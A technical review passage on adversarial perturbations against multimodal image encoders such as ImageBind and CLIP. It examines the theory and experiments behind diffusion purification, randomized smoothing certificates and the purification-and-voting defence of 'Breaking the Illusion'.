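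The experiments also give the attacker an easier task than a real system might. The encoder receives the exact pixels that PGD computed, whereas websites routinely resize and compress uploads. Pulfer and colleagues say that their attack does not survive resizing or flipping and that this limits its real-world impact. Illusions are similarly fragile. When Zhang and colleagues mirrored an illusion left to right, the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings was only 0.40, compared with 0.97 for an unaltered photograph. JPEG compression also undoes most illusions, though an attacker who prepares for it can largely prevent this.

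A success rate of 100% on ImageNet photographs therefore measures the attack against the encoder alone. The success rate against a complete service would depend on which encoder the service uses, whether it has retrained that encoder, how it processes images beforehand and what other checks it makes. An outsider usually knows none of these.

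## Theory: what rebuilding, added noise and voting can guarantee

The attack experiments measure how easily someone can find a harmful perturbation, but a defender wants proof that no perturbation within the budget is harmful. Purification is supported by an informal geometric argument and, for diffusion models, by two theorems, but none of these provides such a proof. Taking a vote over the model's predictions for many noisy copies of an image does provide one, but only for very small perturbations.

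### The manifold argument

Photographs are a tiny part of all possible images, most of which look like static. One can picture photographs as a thin, curved surface (a manifold) in the space of all pixel values. According to the manifold argument, a perturbation pushes a photograph slightly off this surface, into a region where the encoder saw no training images and its output is unreliable. A generative model has learned roughly where the surface is, so it can move the image back. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes purification in these terms.

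For example, suppose an image consists of two numbers, "shape" and "texture". Among natural images, both have Gaussian distributions centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for shape and only 0.01 for texture, so natural images lie close to a line. The defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each number, and an ideal denoiser returns the average of all natural images that could have produced the noisy one. To do this, the denoiser multiplies each number by $s^2/(s^2+0.3^2)$, where $s$ is that number's standard deviation. The factor is 0.92 for shape and 0.001 for texture, so a perturbation of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.0001 in texture but only to 0.092 in shape.

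The denoiser removes changes that make an image unnatural and keeps changes that lead to another natural image. The manifold argument therefore works only if adversarial perturbations make images unnatural, which is an assumption. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* notes that using a diffusion model as a purifier means treating the adversarial signal as noise. Some perturbations don't fit this description. The universal patterns that Huang and colleagues computed look like buildings and lettering, and Wesego and Rooshenas cite a finding that low-frequency perturbations, which vary smoothly across the image, can defeat standard diffusion purification.

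The model must also represent the surface accurately, even for unusual images such as satellite pictures, and return each image to the right part of it. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that denoising from a high noise level can change an image's meaning. The purifier is also a neural network that an attacker can target. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to Defense-GAN, an older purifier that uses a generator to make a replacement for each image. In their view, Defense-GAN assumes both that nobody can craft a perturbation that works against the encoder and the generator together, and that the generator reproduces every feature that later tasks need.

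Wesego and Rooshenas turn the argument into a formula. Given an attacked image $x_a$, their purifier looks for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\|x-x_a\|_2^2+\lambda R(x).$$

The first term keeps the result close to the image received. The second penalises images that are improbable under the diffusion model, and $\lambda$ sets their balance. The squared distance is correct for Gaussian noise, but an attacker chooses the perturbation deliberately. A learned model of adversarial perturbations can replace this term, but training it requires examples of attacks, which makes purification less independent of particular attacks.

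### DiffPure step by step

As described earlier, DiffPure first mixes the attacked image with noise in the proportions $\sqrt{\alpha}$ to $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. Apart from a change of overall scale, this is the same as adding noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha=0.9$, for example, $\sigma$ is 0.33. The calculations below use pixel values from 0 to 1, so $\sigma$ is a third of the range from black to white.

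The second step removes the noise gradually, using the score. This is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would raise its probability fastest. A network that can denoise also provides the score, because the score equals the denoised image minus the noisy one, divided by $\sigma^2$. If $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score and $h$ is a small step in time, each denoising step replaces the current image $x$ with

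$$x+\tfrac12\beta(t)h\left[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\right]+\sqrt{\beta(t)h}\;z.$$

Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the original mixing adds noise at time $t$. The $x$ inside the bracket restores the image's scale, and the score moves it towards natural images. The last term adds a little fresh Gaussian noise $z$, so two runs on the same image give slightly different results. This step repeats until $t$ reaches 0, and then the purified image goes to the classifier.

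Nie and colleagues tested whether the fresh noise matters by comparing this procedure with a version that denoises without it. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with a budget of 8/255. With fresh noise, clean accuracy was slightly lower (89.0% versus 90.8%), but robust accuracy was much higher (70.6% versus 39.9%). They attribute the gain to randomness making the system harder to attack. Part of it may only reflect how hard random systems are to test, since DiffPure's robust scores did not hold up against later, stronger attacks.

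### How much the added noise hides

Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, this is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. It measures how much evidence an average sample gives that it came from $p$ and not from $q$, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. If $p_t$ is the distribution of clean images after noise up to time $t$, and $q_t$ is the same for attacked images, the theorem is

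$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0,$$

with equality only when $p_t=q_t$.

The theorem shows that the divergence between clean and attacked images falls, but not by how much. This fall doesn't show that the images keep their content. A general result in information theory is that no processing applied identically to clean and attacked images can increase the divergence between them, and replacing every image with the same grey square would reduce it to zero.

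A calculation for a single photograph gives an idea of the size. Adding noise to the photograph and to its attacked version produces two Gaussian distributions with the same spread $\sigma$, whose centres differ by the perturbation $\delta$. Their divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A change of 4/255 to each of the 150,528 values has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6.09, or about 37 when squared. With $\sigma=0.5$, the divergence is $37/0.5$, or about 74 nats. An ideal observer who knew both images and saw one noisy copy could tell which image it came from with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error.

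Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ is about 32 times as large as the perturbation at each pixel value, so a single value contributes only 0.0005 nats, but all 150,528 values add up to 74 nats. At $\alpha=0.9$, where $\sigma$ is 0.33, the total is 167 nats. Reducing it to 1 nat would take $\sigma=4.3$, more than four times the full range from black to white, which would leave very little of the photograph.

The theorem compares whole populations of images. The divergence between two populations can't exceed the average divergence between individual pairs of images, but it may well be lower. Even zero divergence between the populations would not guarantee correct answers. If an attacker could turn every cat photograph into one of the dog photographs in the collection, and every dog photograph into one of the cats, the collection as a whole would be unchanged but every label would be wrong.

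A divergence of 74 nats rules out a guarantee from the noise alone at this budget, but it doesn't mean that the attack still works after noise is added. The formula depends only on the perturbation's size, so a harmless random pattern of plus and minus 4/255 also gives 74 nats. The encoder also isn't an ideal observer looking for a known perturbation. If DiffPure restores the right answer, either the denoiser must have removed the perturbation, as it removed the texture change in the example, or the noise must have disrupted a perturbation that PGD had tuned to one exact computation.

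### Choosing the noise level

A second theorem by Nie and colleagues bounds the $\ell_2$ distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\eta+\gamma C_s,$$

where $\gamma$ is half the total of $\beta(t)$ up to the stopping time $t^*$, so it grows with the amount of noise. The theorem assumes that the network's score never has a length above $C_s/2$. The remaining constant depends on the number of pixel values $d$:

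$$C_\eta=\sqrt{2d+4\sqrt{d\log(1/\eta)}+4\log(1/\eta)}.$$

The first term on the right is the size of the attack, and the other two grow with $t^*$. The bound is therefore smallest at $t^*=0, when the purifier leaves the whole perturbation in place. Nie and colleagues use the theorem to show why $t^*$ must not be too large, but it can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

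The bound is also very loose. For a 224 by 224 pixel image and a probability of 99%, $C_\eta$ is about 552. The factor in front of it equals $\sigma$, so the second term is 184 at $\alpha=0.9$. An attack at 4/255 adds 6, which brings the total to 190 even without the third term. Every image is within 194 of a plain mid-grey one, so the bound barely excludes a purifier that returns mid-grey for every input.

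One theorem supports a larger $t^*$ and the other a smaller one, but neither gives the best value, so Nie and colleagues looked for it by experiment. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. On their scale from 0 to 1, the best value was 0.075 for attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and 0.1 for attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. One sentence in the paper swaps these two values, but the results tables and reasoning support the order given here. For an attack that slightly bends the image, the best value was 0.15.

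Although the diffusion model is trained without any attacks, the best setting of $t^*$ still depends on the attack, and the defender has to choose it before the attack. In one comparison, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 77.4% to 81.4%.

Wesego and Rooshenas try to avoid committing to one noise level. TARO denoises the image from a low and a high noise level, giving a fine estimate $u_f$ and a coarse estimate $u_c$, and moves the image towards

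$$u_w=u_c+w(u_f-u_c).$$

With $w=0$ the target is the coarse estimate, which contains less of the perturbation but also less detail. With $w=1$ it is the fine estimate, and $w>1$ exaggerates the difference between the two. They show that the expected squared error of $u_w$ is its squared bias plus its variance, both of which depend on $w$. This holds for any denoiser but bounds neither term, so they choose $w$ using validation images.

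### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it takes any classifier $f$ and builds a new classifier $g$ from it. To classify an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise of spread $\sigma$ many times, applies $f$ to each noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

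$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\left(f(x+\epsilon)=c\right),\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the most common answer with probability $p$, which is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below 99% of the time. This form assumes that a single rival answer has all the remaining probability. If a defender knows that the runner-up has a smaller probability $p_B$ than that, the radius grows to $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$.

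The proof looks for the worst classifier that is compatible with $p$. Adding $\delta$ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The most harmful arrangement would put all the wrong answers on the side towards which the cloud moves, behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The share of right answers would then be

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

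and no other classifier with the same $p$ can do worse. As long as this is above one half, the vote comes out the same.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, a perturbation of norm 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the copies with the right answer, and one of norm 1 leaves at least 63%. The guaranteed share falls to one half at norm 1.16, which is the radius $R$. The ratio $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ also determined the divergence in the earlier calculation. At $R$ the ratio is 2.33 and the divergence is 2.7 nats, compared with 74 nats for the attack at 4/255.

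The proof needs no assumptions about $f$, which can be a neural network of any size and can be random. DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise to the image, so $f$ can consist of DiffPure's denoising steps followed by a classifier, and a vote over many DiffPure runs then has a certificate. The formula also gives a weaker guarantee for a single run. If $\alpha=0.9$ and DiffPure gives the right answer for the clean image in 99% of runs, it will give the right answer in at least 80% of runs after any perturbation of norm 0.5. For a perturbation of norm 6.09, the guaranteed share is practically zero.

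The theorem doesn't cover a vote over copies from a variational autoencoder, which other researchers have tried on ImageBind. The autoencoder samples its code at random after the encoder has processed the attacked image. A small perturbation to the image might move that code a long way, and the theorem doesn't limit how far.

No one can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and 100,000 new ones to count how often that answer occurs. From the count they compute a value that the true $p$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If this value isn't above one half, the procedure abstains, giving no answer. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

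The number of copies limits the certified radius even if they all agree. At 99.9% confidence, 100,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of about 3.8σ, 1,000 certify 2.5σ and 100 certify 1.5σ. A vote over ten copies may help in practice, but even if it is unanimous, it only shows that $p$ is above 0.501, which certifies a radius of 0.003σ.

### What the radius means in pixels

A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by the same amount has an $\ell_2$ norm 388 times that amount. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 therefore covers every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation only up to 1.16/388, or about 0.76/255. That is less than the 1/255 at which Zhang and colleagues gave 93% of photographs the wrong label in ImageBind.

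The certificate does cover larger changes to fewer pixels, such as eight levels on each of 1,000 values at a radius of 1.

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added noise and certified it on 500 test images. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images for which the answer is right and provably stays the same within that radius. The last column of the table converts each radius to an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

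| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Covers every change up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.31/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.97/255 |

Only the last two rows cover a budget of 1/255, and only for fewer than a fifth of the images. Covering 4/255 would require a radius of 6.09. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, reaching that radius would take noise with $\sigma=1.6$, which is much larger than the full range from black to white.

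Higher resolution leaves the certified $\ell_\infty$ budget about the same. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because the noise averages out across neighbouring pixels. An image four times as wide and four times as high tolerates roughly four times the noise, which gives about four times the $\ell_2$ radius. But the $\ell_2$ norm of a uniform change also becomes four times as large, which roughly cancels the gain.

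No proof using the same information could give a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues show that for any perturbation larger than $R$, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer. The actual classifier may well be safe further out, but proving it would take more knowledge of $f$ than the vote provides. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with other kinds of noise, including an asymmetric version whose certified region extends further in some directions than in others.

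### Certificates for CLIP

An ordinary encoder handles heavily noisy images badly because it saw few of them in training. Denoised smoothing therefore runs a denoiser on each noisy copy before the encoder votes on it. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applied this to CLIP-B/32, a vision transformer. As the denoiser, they used the part of a text-to-image generator that enlarges small pictures, which they expected to reconstruct what is already in the image rather than invent new content.

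Choi and colleagues couldn't use popular generators such as Stable Diffusion, which work on a compressed code, because the certificate is based on noise added to the pixels. Their denoiser takes a small picture along with the noisy large one, so they supplied the same noisy image for both. They also had to multiply the time setting for the first copy by 1.8, so that the network treated it as noisier than it was. With $\sigma=0.5$, this adjustment raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 from 8.4% to 17.6%.

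To improve the result, they used the generator to make a few pictures from the class names alone, then trained first the denoiser and then CLIP on these pictures for the task. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for each stage, with $\sigma=0.25$ for the smaller radius and 0.5 for the larger.

| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, noise and vote only | 9.8% | 1.2% |
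| with the denoiser | 29.6% | 17.6% |
| with the denoiser adapted to the task | 31.8% | 19.4% |
| with CLIP adapted as well | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| with a denoiser trained on ImageNet, for comparison | 30.2% | 19.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the denoiser. The fourth row is no longer purification in the strict sense, because it changes the encoder.

On eight other sets of images, the fully adapted system had an average certified accuracy of 44.5% at radius 0.5 and 31.4% at radius 1.0. Its accuracy under attack was higher, at 53.7% and 45.0%. The true robust accuracy at each radius lies between the two figures, because attacks can miss harmful perturbations and certification can fail on images that are safe. The CLIP model that Mao and colleagues had fine-tuned on attacked images had 36.8% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5. This is lower than the fully adapted system's certified accuracy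 at that radius, so a stronger attack within the same radius could not reverse the order.

However, these radii are small when spread across every pixel. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, they cover all attacks that change each pixel value by at most 0.33/255 and 0.66/255 respectively, so the comparison doesn't extend to an attacker who may change every pixel value by one level (1/255).

Certified accuracy also varies by subject, which the averages don't show. Choi and colleagues tested three specialised collections at radius 0.5 and found certified accuracy of 4.3% for diseased crops, 5.8% for skin lesions and 11.0% for EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures. EuroSAT has ten classes, so a classifier that gave the same answer for every picture would have a certified accuracy of around 10% at any radius. Undefended CLIP reached only 42.6% on the unaltered satellite pictures, so the encoder accounts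 for part of the failure. The denoiser may also have done badly, if it had learned little about such pictures.

### Certifying other outputs

All these certificates concern votes on a fixed list of labels, but a chat assistant outputs a sequence of words, and two answers with the same meaning may share few of them. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, address this by classifying each answer, for example as harmful or harmless, or as one of a robot's possible commands, and voting over the classes. The guarantee holds only if the classifier's error rate is limited. They also derive how the radius depends on the number of samples, and find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough with little loss. This saves computation, because each sample requires a full answer from a large model.

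Robustness is harder to guarantee for embeddings, because one embedding may serve many tasks and its builder may not know which. Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal guarantee as a limit on how far the embedding can move when the input changes by a given amount. They argue that certified robustness can't be applied directly to embeddings in this general form, because it is defined for classification.

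A limited guarantee of this kind does follow from a more general theorem that Cohen and colleagues cite. Take any quantity between 0 and 1 that someone computes from an image, and let $m$ be its average over noisy copies. After a perturbation $\delta$, the average can be at most

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(m)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Rescaling a cosine $c$ to $(1+c)/2$ puts it between 0 and 1. The bound then applies to the average cosine with any text, including texts that the system's designers did not anticipate.

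The bound is weak, though, because it allows for cosines anywhere between −1 and 1, while the cosines of right and wrong texts in ImageBind differ by only about 0.2. Suppose an image's noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.09 with an unrelated text, which is the average for unrelated pairs in ImageBind without noise. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a perturbation of norm 0.5, the bound lets the average cosine rise to 0.73, far above the 0.29 of a true pair. It guarantees an average below 0.29 only if the perturbation's norm is under 0.13, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by less than a tenth of one level.

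### Robustness and invariance

Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection to certificates that no single $\ell_\infty$ radius separates images with the same meaning from images with different meanings. They show a perturbation larger than 0.3 that leaves an image looking much the same, and another smaller than 0.3 that makes it look like something else. A radius of 0.3 would exclude the first image, which should keep its embedding, and include the second, whose embedding should change.

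They extend an argument from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which distinguishes two kinds of error. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the meaning hasn't, as in an ordinary attack, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the meaning has changed. A certificate protects only against excessive sensitivity, and if its radius is too large, it guarantees excessive invariance.

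Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, using a model with 87% certified accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.4. They took 100 digits and tried to turn each into a different digit without leaving that radius. An automatic method searched for a similar-looking digit of another class, shifted or rotated it slightly to match the original, and then moved the original towards it. People also made changes by hand. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of human judges agreed on a new label.

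The automatic method succeeded for 37% of the digits and the manual one for 88%. The certified model agreed with the judges on 60% of the automatic examples and 12% of the manual ones. Where they disagreed, the model had kept its answer, as the certificate guaranteed, but that answer was no longer correct.

A better distance measure would solve the problem if it always placed images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

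Defenders of certificates can reply that a certificate applies only to the changes its norm covers, and doesn't imply that everything inside the radius means the same or that everything outside it means something different. The budgets in Zhang and colleagues' counterexample are also much larger than those in use. A change of 0.3 is 77/255, nearly five times the largest budget at which they tested transfer between encoders and almost twenty times 4/255. At 4/255 a photograph of a wolf still shows a wolf, so its embedding should stay steady.

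The reply works less well for $\ell_2$ certificates, the kind that Gaussian smoothing provides. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 19. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 16/255 gives a norm of 24.3. An $\ell_2$ certificate large enough to cover every attack at 16/255 would therefore also cover the pineapple image, and the classifier would have to label it a goldfinch. Current certificates have radii of about 0.5 to 3, which is far too small for this to happen.

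The same comparison applies to the noise that a diffusion purifier adds. With $\sigma=0.5$, the divergence is about 1,190 nats for the attack's full change at 16/255 and 722 nats for the pineapple, and the attack's is larger at every noise level. By this measure, the noise hides the pineapple better than it hides the attack. A purifier that removes the attack and keeps the pineapple must rely on what its denoiser has learned about natural images, and neither of DiffPure's theorems guarantees that it has learned enough.

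## Fixed-attack tests on ImageBind: rebuilding the image and taking a vote

Theory offers no such guarantee, so the case for purifying a shared embedding depends on experiments. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) ran one on ImageBind in *Breaking the Illusion*, using illusions that Zhang and colleagues had published with their attack. The paper later appeared in the Findings track of CVPR 2026, a leading computer vision conference.

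Their defence rebuilds each image ten times and takes a vote over the ten answers. In their main test, 43% of attacked images got their true label back. Without a defence, none of the attacked images got it, and only 42% of the unaltered ones did. These are results for fixed attacks, because nobody had optimised the illusions against the purifier. (The group also attacked through the VAE, which is a different kind of test.)

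### Ten copies and ten answers

Akbarian and colleagues took three ready-made generative models (an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder or VAE, and a diffusion model) and used them without further training. From an image $\tilde x$, which may or may not contain a perturbation, the model $G$ makes $N$ purified images:

$$\hat x_i=G(\tilde x,\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2I),\qquad i=1,\dots,N.$$

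The Gaussian noise $\epsilon_i$ enters the VAE's code or the diffusion model's denoising process, so the copies differ. ImageBind encodes each copy separately, the downstream model turns each embedding into a label, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. Akbarian and colleagues used ten copies because accuracy stopped improving at about that number. The plain autoencoder has no random step, so it makes only one copy and there is no vote.

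They call this majority voting, but a label can win without a majority. Three votes out of ten are enough if no other label gets more than two, so this is really a plurality vote. The difference matters for the formula they give for the attacker's chances. If $\eta$ is the probability that one purified image still produces the attacker's label, the formula puts the probability that the attack survives the vote at

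$$\sum_{k=\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\eta^k(1-\eta)^{N-k}.$$

This formula gives the chance that the attacker's label gets more than half of the votes. With ten copies and $\eta=0.2$, it is 0.6%. But if the other votes all go to different labels, the attacker's label needs only two votes to win, and it has a 62% chance of getting at least two. The formula also treats the copies as independent, although all ten come from the same attacked image and may preserve the same part of the perturbation.

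### Two kinds of accuracy

The results tables have "Rec." and "Img." rows, but only the "Rec." rows report tests of the embedding. In these tests, BindDiffusion generates a picture from ImageBind's embedding, and an image classifier labels the picture.

The "Img." rows appear to come from giving the image directly to the classifier, without ImageBind. Akbarian and colleagues don't say so, but in these rows the undefended illusions got their true label 77% of the time and never the attacker's label. ImageBind's own zero-shot labels would have been very different, because the attack had succeeded against it on every photograph at budgets of 4/255 and above. Zhang and colleagues report the same 77%, and the same 85% for unaltered photographs, using a separate vision transformer trained to classify images.

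An "Img." figure therefore shows whether a purified image is still recognisable, but not whether its embedding has recovered. The VAE's 78% on attacked images is hardly different from the 77% without a defence. The "Img." figures can also reveal damage from purification. The classifier recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs, but only 65% after the autoencoder had rebuilt them.

### What came back in the regenerated images

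The table gives top-1 results for regenerated images, so only the classifier's first choice counts. The last six defences are simple image transformations that Akbarian and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Defence | Unaltered image: true label | Attacked image: true label | Attacked image: attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| autoencoder | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| VAE, one copy | 43% | 22% | 0% |
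| diffusion model, one copy | 39% | 25% | 0% |
| VAE, vote over ten | 46% | 43% | 0% |
| diffusion model, vote over ten | 45% | 34% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Gaussian blur | 29% | 26% | 0% |
| random affine transformation | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| colour jitter | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| horizontal flip | 45% | 17% | 0% |
| random perspective | 26% | 25% | 0% |

Nearly any change to the image, even a mirror flip, stopped the attacker's label from appearing. The attack success rate is therefore not useful for comparing these defences, and the vote could lower it almost no further. Recovering the true label was much harder.

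The autoencoder reached 18% accuracy both with and without an attack. Its short code probably loses the perturbation together with much of the detail that ImageBind and BindDiffusion need. Its accuracy on attacked images was close to the VAE's 22%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 42% to 18%.

A single pass through the VAE left accuracy on unaltered images about the same and restored roughly half of that accuracy on attacked ones. Voting raised accuracy on attacked images from 22% to 43% for the VAE and from 25% to 34% for the diffusion model.

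Akbarian and colleagues point out that attacked images with their defence (43%) did slightly better than unaltered images in the normal system (42%). But the 43% comes from a vote over ten regenerated images, while the 42% comes from only one. Unaltered images that also went through the VAE and the vote reached 46%. A vote over ten images generated from unaltered, unpurified images is missing from the comparison.

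They also present the rise from 42% to 46% as a 4% improvement in cross-modal alignment. The figures are label accuracies, not cosine similarities, and the rise is too small to mean much. Flipping the photographs left to right raised accuracy from 42% to 45%, although a flip adds no information about their content.

### Why a vote can rescue a label that is usually wrong

Suppose a photograph shows a wolf, and each regenerated image has a 22% chance of getting the label "wolf", independently of the others. The wrong labels are scattered over so many classes that none of them occurs twice. Ten pictures might be labelled wolf, fox, sled, bear, wolf and five other things, and "wolf" would win with two votes. The chance of at least two wolves is

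$$1-0.78^{10}-10\times0.22\times0.78^{9}\approx0.68,$$

so a label that is right 22% of the time wins the vote 68% of the time. This works because ImageNet has 1,000 classes over which the errors can scatter. If "wolf" and "not a wolf" were the only possible labels, "wolf" would get a majority only about 1% of the time.

The advantage shrinks when many of the errors are the same label. Suppose each picture has a 30% chance of being labelled "husky", with the remaining wrong labels still scattered. If a coin toss settles ties, "wolf" now wins about 36% of votes over ten pictures and about 13% over a hundred. "Husky" is the most likely label for each picture, so adding pictures makes it more likely to win the vote.

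Errors can also depend on the photograph. If the purifier always worked for 22 of 100 photographs and always failed for the other 78, every vote would be unanimous and accuracy would stay at 22%.

The measurements suggest that this happens to some extent. If the errors had been independent and scattered, the vote would have raised the VAE's accuracy on unaltered images from 43% to about 97%, but it reached only 46%. BindDiffusion apparently renders some photographs recognisably nearly every time and others hardly ever.

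Both VAE results would make sense if the generator could handle about 43 in every 100 photographs, and the purified copies of an attacked image gave the right label about half the time for those 43 and never for the rest. A single copy would then be right about 22% of the time overall, and the vote would recover nearly all of the 43. Voting would therefore restore almost all the accuracy that this pipeline was capable of. Confirming this would require results for individual images, but Akbarian and colleagues report only averages.

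### Which step supplies the variety?

A vote helps only if the ten answers differ, and in the defence as described, the differences come from the purifier. But BindDiffusion is also a diffusion model, so it can generate different pictures from the same embedding. A comparison with the original attack paper suggests that it did. When the classifier ran on the images themselves, Akbarian and colleagues' undefended top-1 figures match those of Zhang and colleagues. For regenerated images, some figures differ by two points. Illusions produced the attacker's label 62% of the time in one paper and 64% in the other. Fresh random noise in the generator would explain these differences.

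The VAE, on the other hand, may have produced ten almost identical copies. A VAE is trained with a regularising term whose weight can be adjusted. *SpeeDiff* (2026), a paper on diffusion models that work on compressed codes, reports that as this weight rises from zero, so does the average standard deviation the VAE predicts for its codes. At zero, the VAE is effectively an ordinary autoencoder. The best weight for generating images in *SpeeDiff* was only 0.00001.

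Akbarian and colleagues do not name their VAE, so its spread is unknown. But all twelve of its "Img." results, both accuracies and cosines, are the same with and without the vote. This could happen if the ten copies were nearly identical, or if the results for one copy were reused. The diffusion model's "Img." results change by up to one percentage point with the vote.

If most of the variety comes from BindDiffusion, the vote is correcting more for an unreliable picture generator than for the attack. In that case, purifying each image once, generating ten pictures from that one embedding and taking a vote might work just as well. Comparing the result with 43% would test this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

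### JPEG, blur and small shifts

Akbarian and colleagues compare their best system, the VAE with voting, against the six simple transformations, which they describe as the mitigation strategies of Zhang and colleagues. They stress the gain over the best of these, from 32% to 43%. But Zhang and colleagues had used only JPEG compression to clean images. They used the six transformations together to detect attacks, by comparing an image's embedding with that of a transformed copy. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings averaged 0.88 for unaltered photographs and 0.37 for illusions.

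Akbarian and colleagues also don't mention a vote for the simple transformations, so their comparison changes both the cleaning method and the number of answers. Among the defences that used a single copy, the VAE (22%) scored below JPEG (25%), blur (26%) and the random affine transformation (32%), which typically rotates, shifts and rescales the image a little. The diffusion model (25%) did no better than JPEG.

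These differences are small enough to be partly chance, so they don't prove that rebuilding an image is worse than shifting it. But they don't support the claim that a generative model removes the perturbation better because it has learned what natural images look like. The gap between 43% and 32% could come entirely from the vote.

Voting would be easy to add to the simple methods. Affine transformation, perspective change and colour jitter all use random settings, so ten runs would give ten different copies. JPEG, blur and flipping give the same output every time, but voting could still help them if BindDiffusion makes the copies differ.

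The evidence that the VAE works better is stronger on unaltered images. Accuracy was 43% after one pass through the VAE, compared with 37% after JPEG, 36% after the affine transformation and 29% after blur. Only the flip did as well, and it recovered just 17% on attacked images. But the VAE's advantage over JPEG is only six photographs in a hundred, so this result also needs a larger test.

Regenerated images are an indirect measure, since BindDiffusion fails on most photographs even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression more directly, by checking ImageBind's zero-shot labels at an attack budget of 16/255. Compression reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%. On AudioCLIP, the attack still succeeded 27% of the time with the same defence, so how well a transformation stops a fixed attack can vary considerably between encoders.

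### How far the embedding returns

The cosine similarities don't depend on the generator, but Akbarian and colleagues misdescribe one of them in their introduction. They write that purification raised an attacked image's cosine with the correct text label from 0.11 to 0.82. Their results table gives the same two figures, along with a score of exactly 1 for an unaltered, undefended image. That score can't be the image's cosine with its true label, because the organic alignment in ImageBind is only about 0.29. The figures must measure similarity to the unaltered image, which has a cosine of 1 with itself.

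The supplement to *Breaking the Illusion* confirms this. It lists the cosine between each unaltered image and its purified version, and the values match the disputed column for every shared method except JPEG (0.85 in the supplement and 0.91 in the paper). The table combines the two sources.

| Defence | Unaltered image, before and after purification | Purified attacked image and unaltered original | Purified attacked image and attacked image | Purified attacked image and attacker's text |
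|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.72 |
| VAE with vote | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| diffusion model with vote | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| JPEG | 0.91 or 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| blur | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
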